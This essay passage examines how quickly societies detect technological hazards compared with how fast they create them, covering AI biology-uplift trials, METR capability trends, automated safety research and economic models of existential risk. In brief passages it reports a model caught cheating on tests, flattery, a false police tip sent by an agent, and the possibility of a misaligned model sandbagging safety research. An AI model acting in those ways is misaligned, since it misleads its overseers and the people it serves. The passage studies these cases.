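A good experiment takes time, and the models change while it runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one of the best so far, a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. Over the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

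In the AI group 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, or about four people against five. The difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the other group's to nearly three times as high. The individual tasks are more informative, and the AI group did better in four of the five. In growing cells, it succeeded 69 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the other group. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values included no benefit.

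This trial gave much better evidence than any written exam, because models can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to someone doing it. But the results appeared in February 2026, eight months after the trial began.

The non-profit METR has measured how much models change in that time. It defined a *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If a finding takes *d* months, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of:

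2^(*d* ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 days (withdrawing the flattering update) | 2 percent |
| 72 days (discovering the false police tip) | 1.6-fold |
| 8 months (publishing the biology trial) | 4.7-fold |

By the time the trial's results became public, the best models could handle software tasks nearly five times as long as the best models could when the trial began. The results were still accurate for the models tested, but most people were about to stop using those models.

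The eight-month factor of 4.7 depends on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. That puts the factor between about 4.1 and 5.5. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since one kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

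It is less certain that these tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models completed in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's models completed. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If real work is the better guide, a study goes out of date more slowly than the table suggests. The ability to complete longer software tasks also does not translate directly into more help with growing cells. Still, Hong and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, and somebody would have to repeat the trial to find out how much those models help.

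Tests of AI capabilities become less informative as models improve. In March 2026, METR researcher Cotra (2026) described one model's estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Models were already completing nearly all the tasks in the test set, so it could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one, and METR had to add much longer tasks.

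Outsiders also depend on companies for evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Tobacco companies kept their results from outside scientists altogether. METR at least saw the material and could tell readers that it was missing, but other researchers can't check conclusions that rest on it.

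Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may expose people to serious harm. In 2025, several companies acted before they had conclusive evidence. They released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

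### AI as a safety researcher

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, slow trials matter less. There is some evidence that it can help. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write many of the questions that revealed flattery. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, and the system helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also caught it cheating many times.

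More recent systems carry out whole research projects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But someone had already identified each problem and worked out how to measure it, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again.

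Judging which research is worth doing is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs, luck could move a score by about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one below it. The low score may be bad luck, but the newer models showed no sign of the improvement one would expect given how much better they had become at software and mathematics.

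METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Models improve very quickly on tasks whose results someone can check and more slowly on open-ended ones, partly because of how companies train them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program rewards the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check a proof or run code in seconds, but badly when nobody can say what success would look like or when finding out takes years.

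The search for hazards involves both kinds of task. Whether a new model flatters people is fairly easy to check, and so is a suspected flaw in software. Asking what else might go wrong is open-ended. In 1975, for example, the experts studying nuclear war had good answers to the questions they asked, but they did not ask about smoke.

### Turning AI labour to safety

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, made the fullest case for relying on AI's help. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems do AI research, which produces more capable systems that do more of it. In the other, people use safe AI systems to make the next generation safer and to measure its risks, so they can build it without losing control of it. Carlsmith wants companies and governments to put enough of the available AI labour into the second loop for it to keep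 up with the first.

Carlsmith thinks this labour should strengthen three abilities. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given system would be. The third is the ability to hold back development when the risk is too high. This resembles the optimists' claim that greater capability brings better knowledge of hazards, but Carlsmith thinks people have to make that happen. Companies can earn money by using AI to build better AI, but they have much less commercial reason to use it to look for problems.

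The plan relies on a period when models can help a great deal but cannot yet overpower the people using them. Critics doubt that this period will last long enough, or that it will exist at all. Models may become good at building AI well before they become good at making it safe, and the gap between their performance on checkable and open-ended tasks gives some reason to expect this. A model with bad aims might also deliberately do safety research badly while doing other work well.

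The 2026 experiments most directly support the objection that people may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. An AI system could produce a thousand plausible proposals overnight, but they would be of little use if neither it nor its supervisors could pick out the valuable ones. People do this better than models, though experts also disagree with one another in a sizeable share of cases.

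In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith addresses this problem by sorting research by how easily people can judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, some is ordinary experimental science, and some is conceptual, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a very capable model is safe. Carlsmith hopes to automate the more checkable work first and use its results to help with the rest. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents suggest that the first step is feasible, but there is much less evidence for the second.

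One reader of *AI for AI safety* complained that its categories describe the debate about the subject better than the real-world problem. That is fair, since the essay contains no experiments. But its proposal has practical uses that don't depend on AI judging research well. AI agents could run thousands of tests on every new version of a model for known failures such as flattery, which OpenAI had no release test for in 2025, although researchers had been measuring it since 2022. Agents could also read test records as they are written. A system that flagged every form a model sent to a government website might have found the Philadelphia tip the same day, even though Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms.

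## What the cases share, where they differ and what faster science changes

Each detection lag in this table starts at the technology's first wide use. Several hazards were discovered in stages, so some rows give more than one figure.

| Hazard | Who found it | Tools | Foresight or discovery after exposure | Detection lag | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone | Two university chemists new to the atmosphere | A gas detector, laboratory reaction rates and a calculation | Foresight, prompted by gas already in the air | 44 years from first production, about 25 from mass use | No ozone loss that anyone had measured |
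| Cigarettes and lung cancer | Doctors and statisticians | Interviews and arithmetic | After exposure | About 65 years from the rolling machine, just over 30 from common use by young British men | Yearly lung cancer deaths in England and Wales up from 612 to 9,287 in 25 years |
| Leaded petrol | A geochemist, then a physician | Very clean lead measurements, milk teeth and IQ tests | After exposure | 42 years to the contamination, 56 to the harm to children | Two generations of children had grown up with it |
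| Global warming | Chemists, physicists and meteorologists | Pencil and paper, later computers | Foresight | About 90 years to Arrhenius, 170 to the Charney report | About 0.3°C of warming by 1979 |
| Nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria | Bomb physicists (burning air), atmospheric scientists (nuclear winter), a mixed group of biologists (mirror bacteria) | Theory, computer models and existing experiments | Foresight | None for burning air or mirror bacteria, 37 years for nuclear winter | None from these three |
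| PFAS and medicines | An outside toxicologist and the makers (PFAS), regulators and doctors (medicines) | Blood tests, health studies and side-effect reports | Mostly after exposure | PFAS: 17 years to the first outside clue, about 60 to good evidence of disease. Medicines: a median of 4.2 years to a first safety event | PFAS in the blood of over 98 percent of Americans |
| Software and encryption flaws | Security researchers and AI models | Reading and testing code, mathematics | Often before any known attack, but in systems already in use | 25 years for Shellshock | Usually little until an attacker finds the flaw |
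| AI systems | Users, company staff and outside testers | Reading replies and records, experiments | Both | 3 days for the flattering update, 72 for the false police tip | Little known harm in those two cases, unclear for slower harms |

The newest technology has the shortest lags, as the optimists predict, but the date explains less than it seems to. PFAS came into use about a quarter of a century after leaded petrol, yet good evidence that they made people ill took just as long to arrive as it had for lead. Lags also depend on how easy the harm is to see and whether anyone has to look for it. Users could see the chatbot's flattery in a single reply, and the law makes companies test medicines.

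### The makers rarely had the right knowledge

In most of these cases, the people who found the hazard worked in a different field from the people who created it. The exceptions are the bomb physicists, the programmers and the AI companies, who knew enough to find at least some of their own hazards. Igniting the atmosphere would have been a nuclear reaction, and a software flaw is a mistake in code. The damage CFCs do to the ozone layer was outside their makers' field.

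AI doesn't speed up every field of science equally. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months comes mostly from software tasks. If AI helps chemists invent substances much more than it helps doctors and ecologists study them, the people who find hazards will fall further behind.

Optimists can reply that a single AI model can draw on many fields. By 1973, scientists had published most of what Molina and Rowland needed. A model trained on all of it could probably have connected CFCs to ozone loss in minutes if somebody had asked what eventually happens to CFCs. Lovelock didn't ask, and models have so far done little better than chance at identifying which safety research is worth doing. But someone could write the question once and use a model to answer it for every chemical on the market, which no group of human experts has the time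 to do.

Scientific institutions have been slow to make such connections. The European Environment Agency complained in 2013 that barriers between scientific disciplines remained despite frequent calls for coordination. It also repeated its 2001 warning that the innovative power of science seemed to be "outstripping its ability to predict the consequences of its applications".

### What it means to find hazards as fast as people create them

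In step 2 of their argument, the optimists claim that a more capable society finds hazards at least as fast as it creates them. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why this is less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppose people create *c* new hazards a year. Each year they also find a share *d* of the hazards that nobody has identified yet. If the undiscovered stock is *S*, it changes each year by:

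*c* − *dS*

The stock stops changing when these two terms are equal, so it settles at *c* ÷ *d*. Now suppose AI makes people create hazards five times as fast and find each one twice as fast:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New hazards a year (*c*) | 10 | 50 |
| Yearly rate of discovery (*d*) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average time until discovery | 10 years | 5 years |
| Undiscovered stock (*c* ÷ *d*) | 100 | 250 |
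| Discoveries a year | 10 | 50 |

In both columns people find exactly as many hazards as they create. This happens however slow detection is, once the number of undiscovered hazards stops changing. If *d* were only 0.01, that number would be 1,000, all of them in use. A count of discoveries therefore can't show whether a society is safe.

People live with 2.5 times as many unknown hazards, even though they find five times as many a year and find each one in half the time. Looking only at the discoveries would therefore make AI seem a great success. To keep the stock of unknown hazards at 100, AI would have to make finding each hazard five times as fast, matching the fivefold rise in creation. "Faster than it creates them" should therefore mean that *d* grows by a larger factor than *c*.

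The model assumes that people create hazards at a steady rate. If *c* instead grows by 10 percent a year while *d* stays at 0.1, the stock never levels off, and people find only about half as many hazards each year as they create. It also assumes that a larger stock automatically leads to more discoveries, which fails if the number of experts or laboratories is fixed. If an agency can identify at most 20 hazards a year while companies create 50, it falls at least 30 further behind each year.

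It also treats all hazards as equally harmful and equally easy to find, which could make the result too gloomy. As the study of European waters suggested, a few chemicals may do most of the harm. If AI finds the worst hazards first, 250 undiscovered minor ones may be less dangerous than 100 that include one as harmful as leaded petrol. If AI mainly finds hazards that are easy to test for, the result could instead be too optimistic.

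### Growth while the evidence develops

The stock model ignores how widely people use a hazardous product by the time they discover the danger. A second illustration includes this. Suppose that use grows at a rate *g*, and that the detection lag has two parts. The research part lasts *A* years and gets shorter as science speeds up. The latency part lasts *B* years and does not. By the time of detection, use has grown from its starting level by a factor of:

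exp(*g*(*A* + *B*))

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Now suppose that AI makes both research and the growth in use *k* times as fast. The research part shrinks to *A* ÷ *k* and the growth rate rises to *kg*, so the factor becomes:

exp(*kg*(*A* ÷ *k* + *B*)) = exp(*gA* + *kgB*)

In the research part, the two effects of AI cancel out. In the latency part they don't, because use grows faster and the wait is as long as before. With 5 percent growth and ten years for each part, the results are:

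| Speed-up (*k*) | Detection lag | Use at detection, compared with the start | Total use before detection, in years at the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 2.7-fold | 34 |
| 2 | 15 years | 4.5-fold | 35 |
| 4 | 12.5 years | 12-fold | 56 |

With a fourfold speed-up, people discover the hazard seven and a half years sooner, but by then use has grown 12-fold instead of 2.7-fold. So a shorter detection lag doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Total use is probably the better guide to the harm from a poison that builds up in the body. It rises from 34 to 56 with a fourfold speed-up, much less than use at detection does, and hardly changes with a twofold speed-up.

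The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI speeds up research and use equally. If research becomes four times as fast, but use grows only 1.5 times as fast because factories and shops take time to build, use grows about 2.6-fold before detection, slightly less than without AI. If use grew 1.6 times as fast, it would grow by the same amount before detection as without AI. This favours the optimists for products that need new factories, but not for software, which can reach hundreds of millions of people in weeks. The model also assumes that use can keep growing, but a product that a quarter of the world already uses can't grow 12-fold.

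Faster change also makes old evidence easier to dismiss. The European Environment Agency observes that a technology has often changed by the time scientists confirm it is harmful, and people then assume that the new version is safe. The replacement of PFOA with GenX is an example.

### Whether better science can shorten the wait

Optimists can object that researchers don't always have to wait out the latency period. Molina and Rowland calculated what chlorine would do to ozone without waiting for skin cancers to appear. With better simulations, researchers could do this for more products. They could also look for early biological markers, measurable changes in the body that appear long before illness. DuPont's toxicologists saw enlarged livers in rats about fifty years before the health study linked PFOA to disease in people.

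In the growth model, these methods would have to reveal in two and a half years what now takes ten to cancel the effect of a fourfold speed-up. That seems feasible for some hazards. For example, a chemical that damages DNA may do so within hours, although the resulting cancer takes decades to develop.

Markers can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. By 1989 a large trial had shown that patients taking two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. To learn whether a marker is reliable, researchers usually have to follow some people until they fall ill or die.

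Simulations have a similar limit, because they include only the processes that someone thought to put in. Models of the ozone layer left out reactions on ice clouds, so they missed the Antarctic hole. Both methods should therefore work best for new products that do harm in familiar ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks* found that societies also manage such hazards best, so AI may help most with hazards that people already manage fairly well.

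### What people can learn from having survived

People have survived every hazard in the table so far, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem that technology is less dangerous than pessimists think. As with the Trinity test, people can only study a history that they survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this limit makes the past look safer than it was. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

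They illustrate the problem with a single possible eruption. Suppose that it had a 50 percent chance of happening, and that people had a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Now imagine 1,000 planets like this. On 500 of them the volcano stays quiet. On the other 500 it erupts, and people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the past, just 50, or 9 percent, have had an eruption. Geologists who relied on that figure would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the general factor is:

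(1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*

As *Q* approaches zero, this grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out some of the evidence, because long survival is itself a sign that disasters are rare. Suppose there are also 1,000 quieter planets, with only a 10 percent chance of an eruption in each period. After ten periods, people survive on about 389 of the quieter planets but on only two or three of the dangerous ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should therefore be almost certain it is a quieter one.

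Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out when the record is long. If there have been *r* eruptions in *n* periods and none was fatal, the probability of that history is proportional to:

*P*^*r* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *r*) × *Q*^*r*

The first two terms are the same as for a coin that lands heads *r* times in *n* tosses. The last term, the chance of surviving all *r* eruptions, doesn't depend on *P*, so it doesn't affect which value of *P* fits the record best. Survivors can therefore estimate the chance of an eruption from how often eruptions have happened, as they would with a coin.

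The remaining disagreement is whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom questioned this in the debate about the Brookhaven accelerator. Thomas answers that people should go by the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. This seems right. If a researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them live to 100, that is evidence about their health, but it would not be if the researcher had gone looking for centenarians.

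Even so, Thomas's argument offers little comfort about new technology, because the record is so short, with only about 81 years since the first atomic bomb. By the rule of three, surviving that long rules out only a yearly risk of extinction above about 3.7 percent. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, people would still have had a 44 percent chance of surviving this long. There is no record yet for mirror bacteria or a much more capable AI system.

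### Learning from mistakes

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had earlier defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential (*Existential Risks*, 2002). People usually handle danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He concluded that people must foresee such a danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

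Most of the hazards in the table were not existential, and people learned about many of them from the terrible damage they did. But nobody can choose in advance which kind of hazard a new technology will have. Crutzen pointed out that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, the ozone layer might have collapsed before chemists could work out why. Foresight also has limits. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in his list of ways the world might end, because it would be foolish to assume that people had thought of every serious risk.

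The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for trial and error. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that "without error there is no learning". People who demand proof that nothing will go wrong can't do anything new. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve because people use them and fix what breaks.

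Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing harm in advance, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody expected. Endless things might go wrong, so a society that tries to guard against all of them will use up the resources it needs for the disaster it failed to predict. Wildavsky preferred to guard only against the most likely or most dangerous possibilities and to keep a variety of technologies. For example, if one of several energy sources turned out badly, people could switch to the others.

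Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that between 1870 and 1970, nearly every increase in American industry and wealth came with greater safety from accidents and disease. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's 1988 book on the subject, the lawyer Peter Huber said that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is even roughly right, a costly safety rule can make people poorer and so kill more of them than it saves.

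But an average over a century does not show how a little more wealth affects safety now. Katzman (1988), reviewing the same book, *Searching for Safety*, accepted that richer societies are safer on average but pointed out that wealthy Nevada had a much lower life expectancy than poorer Utah. Beyond some point, the drink, rich food and stressful work that come with wealth may cancel out its benefits.

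The sociologist James Short argued in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) that many of the hazards Wildavsky called new were older ones that scientists had discovered through research and careful monitoring. Part of the gain in safety, he said, came from those discoveries. Short was replying to Wildavsky's argument that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers, because society keeps getting safer despite a continuous supply of new hazards. Governments paid for much of the monitoring, and Short doubted that it would have happened under the policies Wildavsky favoured.

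The cases suggest that trial and error works only when people notice the error soon, can tell what caused it, and have some way to reverse it. The flattering chatbot met all three conditions, while leaded petrol met none, because the harm was slight in each child and everyone was exposed.

Wildavsky relied on what he called the rule of sacrifice, under which a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Short points out that this requires the parts to fail independently. If every country puts the same additive in its petrol, everybody is effectively part of a single trial. The European Environment Agency favours precaution far more than Wildavsky did, but it draws a similar lesson. It blames the near-monopolies of leaded petrol, CFCs, PCBs and asbestos for making their harm so widespread and long-lasting, and recommends keeping alternatives in use.

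Wildavsky and Bostrom also disagree less than their slogans suggest. By Short's account, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Existential risks rarely meet both conditions. But in the 1979 letter, Wildavsky accepted that "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left", which is close to Bostrom's position. He differed from Bostrom in expecting such cases to be rare and worrying more about the cost of guarding against imaginary dangers.

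### Whether going faster could be safer

Slowing down can also be dangerous, because it gives existing dangers more time to do harm. Suppose the world faces a period in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. The total risk is about 10 percent if the period lasts 100 years, but about 5 percent if development is twice as fast and shortens it to 50.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a general version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They call the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe the hazard rate, and assume at first that it depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then reduces the total risk because people spend less time at each level of technology. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually however fast technology advances, but if it does fall, faster progress brings safety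 sooner.

Their second point is that rich people are willing to give up more for safety. When people are poor, an extra dollar of food or housing is worth a lot, so they accept dangerous technology that makes them richer. As they get richer, extra spending matters less and they have more to lose. Risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, this makes long-term survival possible only if each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

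In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at about 0.1 percent a year and have it begin to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65 percent. Jumping forward by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is large if the whole human future is at stake, but a fairly small error elsewhere in the model could outweigh it.

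The argument needs some strong assumptions. One is that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the danger from technology grows with its level, while protection improves only with the passing of time. Let the hazard rate after *t* years be:

technology level ÷ (1 + *t*)²

If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14 percent. If it grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total risk has no limit and catastrophe is certain. Latency creates the same kind of problem, because more research doesn't shorten the time a harm takes to appear.

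Another assumption is that the danger comes from having a technology and not from developing it. If each new experiment carries its own risk, like a turn at Russian roulette, doing the same experiments sooner makes no difference to the total. Suppose instead that the yearly risk grows with the speed of development raised to some power *z*. Doubling the speed halves the time and multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*z*, so the total changes by a factor of:

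2^(*z* − 1)

The total stays the same if *z* is 1, falls if it is smaller and rises by about 41 percent if it is 1.5. The total might rise if haste makes people careless or leaves no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. In the model, sensible regulation makes it more likely that speed still helps, particularly when one safety measure can cover many experiments, as testing sewage for new diseases does and protective equipment in each laboratory does not.

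Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that a planner responds sensibly to the danger, and they acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result. One benefit of growth in their model is that it makes people willing to regulate severely, so they stress that they are not arguing against regulation.

Their most important assumption about the discovery of hazards, which they mention less, is that the planner always knows how the hazard rate depends on technology and policy. Richer people will pay more to get rid of a danger, but only if they know it exists. Americans kept getting richer during the decades when they burned leaded petrol, and hardly any of them used that wealth to avoid it.

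The stock model can also support speed if the list of hazards is fixed. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, and each remains undiscovered for an average of ten years without AI and five years with it. AI then cuts the total from 10,000 years of unknown danger to 5,000, even though more of the hazards exist at once. But this reduction disappears if AI also leads people to invent hazards they would otherwise never have made, or if faster growth exposes many more people to each one.

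In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Their explanation, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that growth can be too fast if running more experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, but stopping altogether is not the safest choice as long as existing technology poses any risk.

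*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a less favourable result with a model in which the risk of extinction rises with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it. If extra wealth loses its value quickly, a planner would almost never accept advanced AI under these conditions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, survival is possible only under the same assumption about wealth. The results differ because people in their model can spend money on safety, while in *The Economics of p(doom)* they can only refuse the technology.

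The assumption that safe and dangerous work speed up together may also fail for AI. A commenter on an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people, and gains more from extra computing power, than work on building a safe one. If he is right, faster growth would help the dangerous work more than the safe work.

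### Protective technologies first

An alternative to speeding up or slowing down all technology is *differential technological development*, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. A profitable technology is very hard to ban permanently, but people may be able to affect the order in which technologies arrive. For example, they could develop vaccines and disease sensors before methods of engineering viruses become cheap.

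Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this could reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that even several years of it could be valuable if very powerful AI is close. It would only require putting some effort into goals other than making science faster, without anyone having to slow science down.

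It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. The drug-design software that Urbina's team used could propose medicines or nerve agents, and a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Bostrom thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was worth getting early because it could help with other dangers. He accepted that it had its own dangers but expected that people would have to face them eventually. That may be true, but facing them later could still be better if the delay gives people time to learn to build such a system safely.

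Nobody can develop a specific defence against an unknown hazard, but some protection works against many hazards at once. In these cases, this was often sustained measurement, such as the ozone readings at Halley Bay and the routine recording of causes of death. Governments could also store blood samples and start health records when a new product goes on sale, so that researchers would have a baseline if something went wrong.

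They could also limit how fast people adopt a product until its slower effects have time to appear. In the growth model, suppose research runs four times as fast but use still grows at only 5 percent a year. By the time people detect the hazard, use has grown 1.9-fold instead of 12-fold. The harm from delay depends on the product. Delaying a slightly better kitchen glue by a few years would hardly matter, but delaying a vaccine that long in an epidemic could kill far more people than any side effect.
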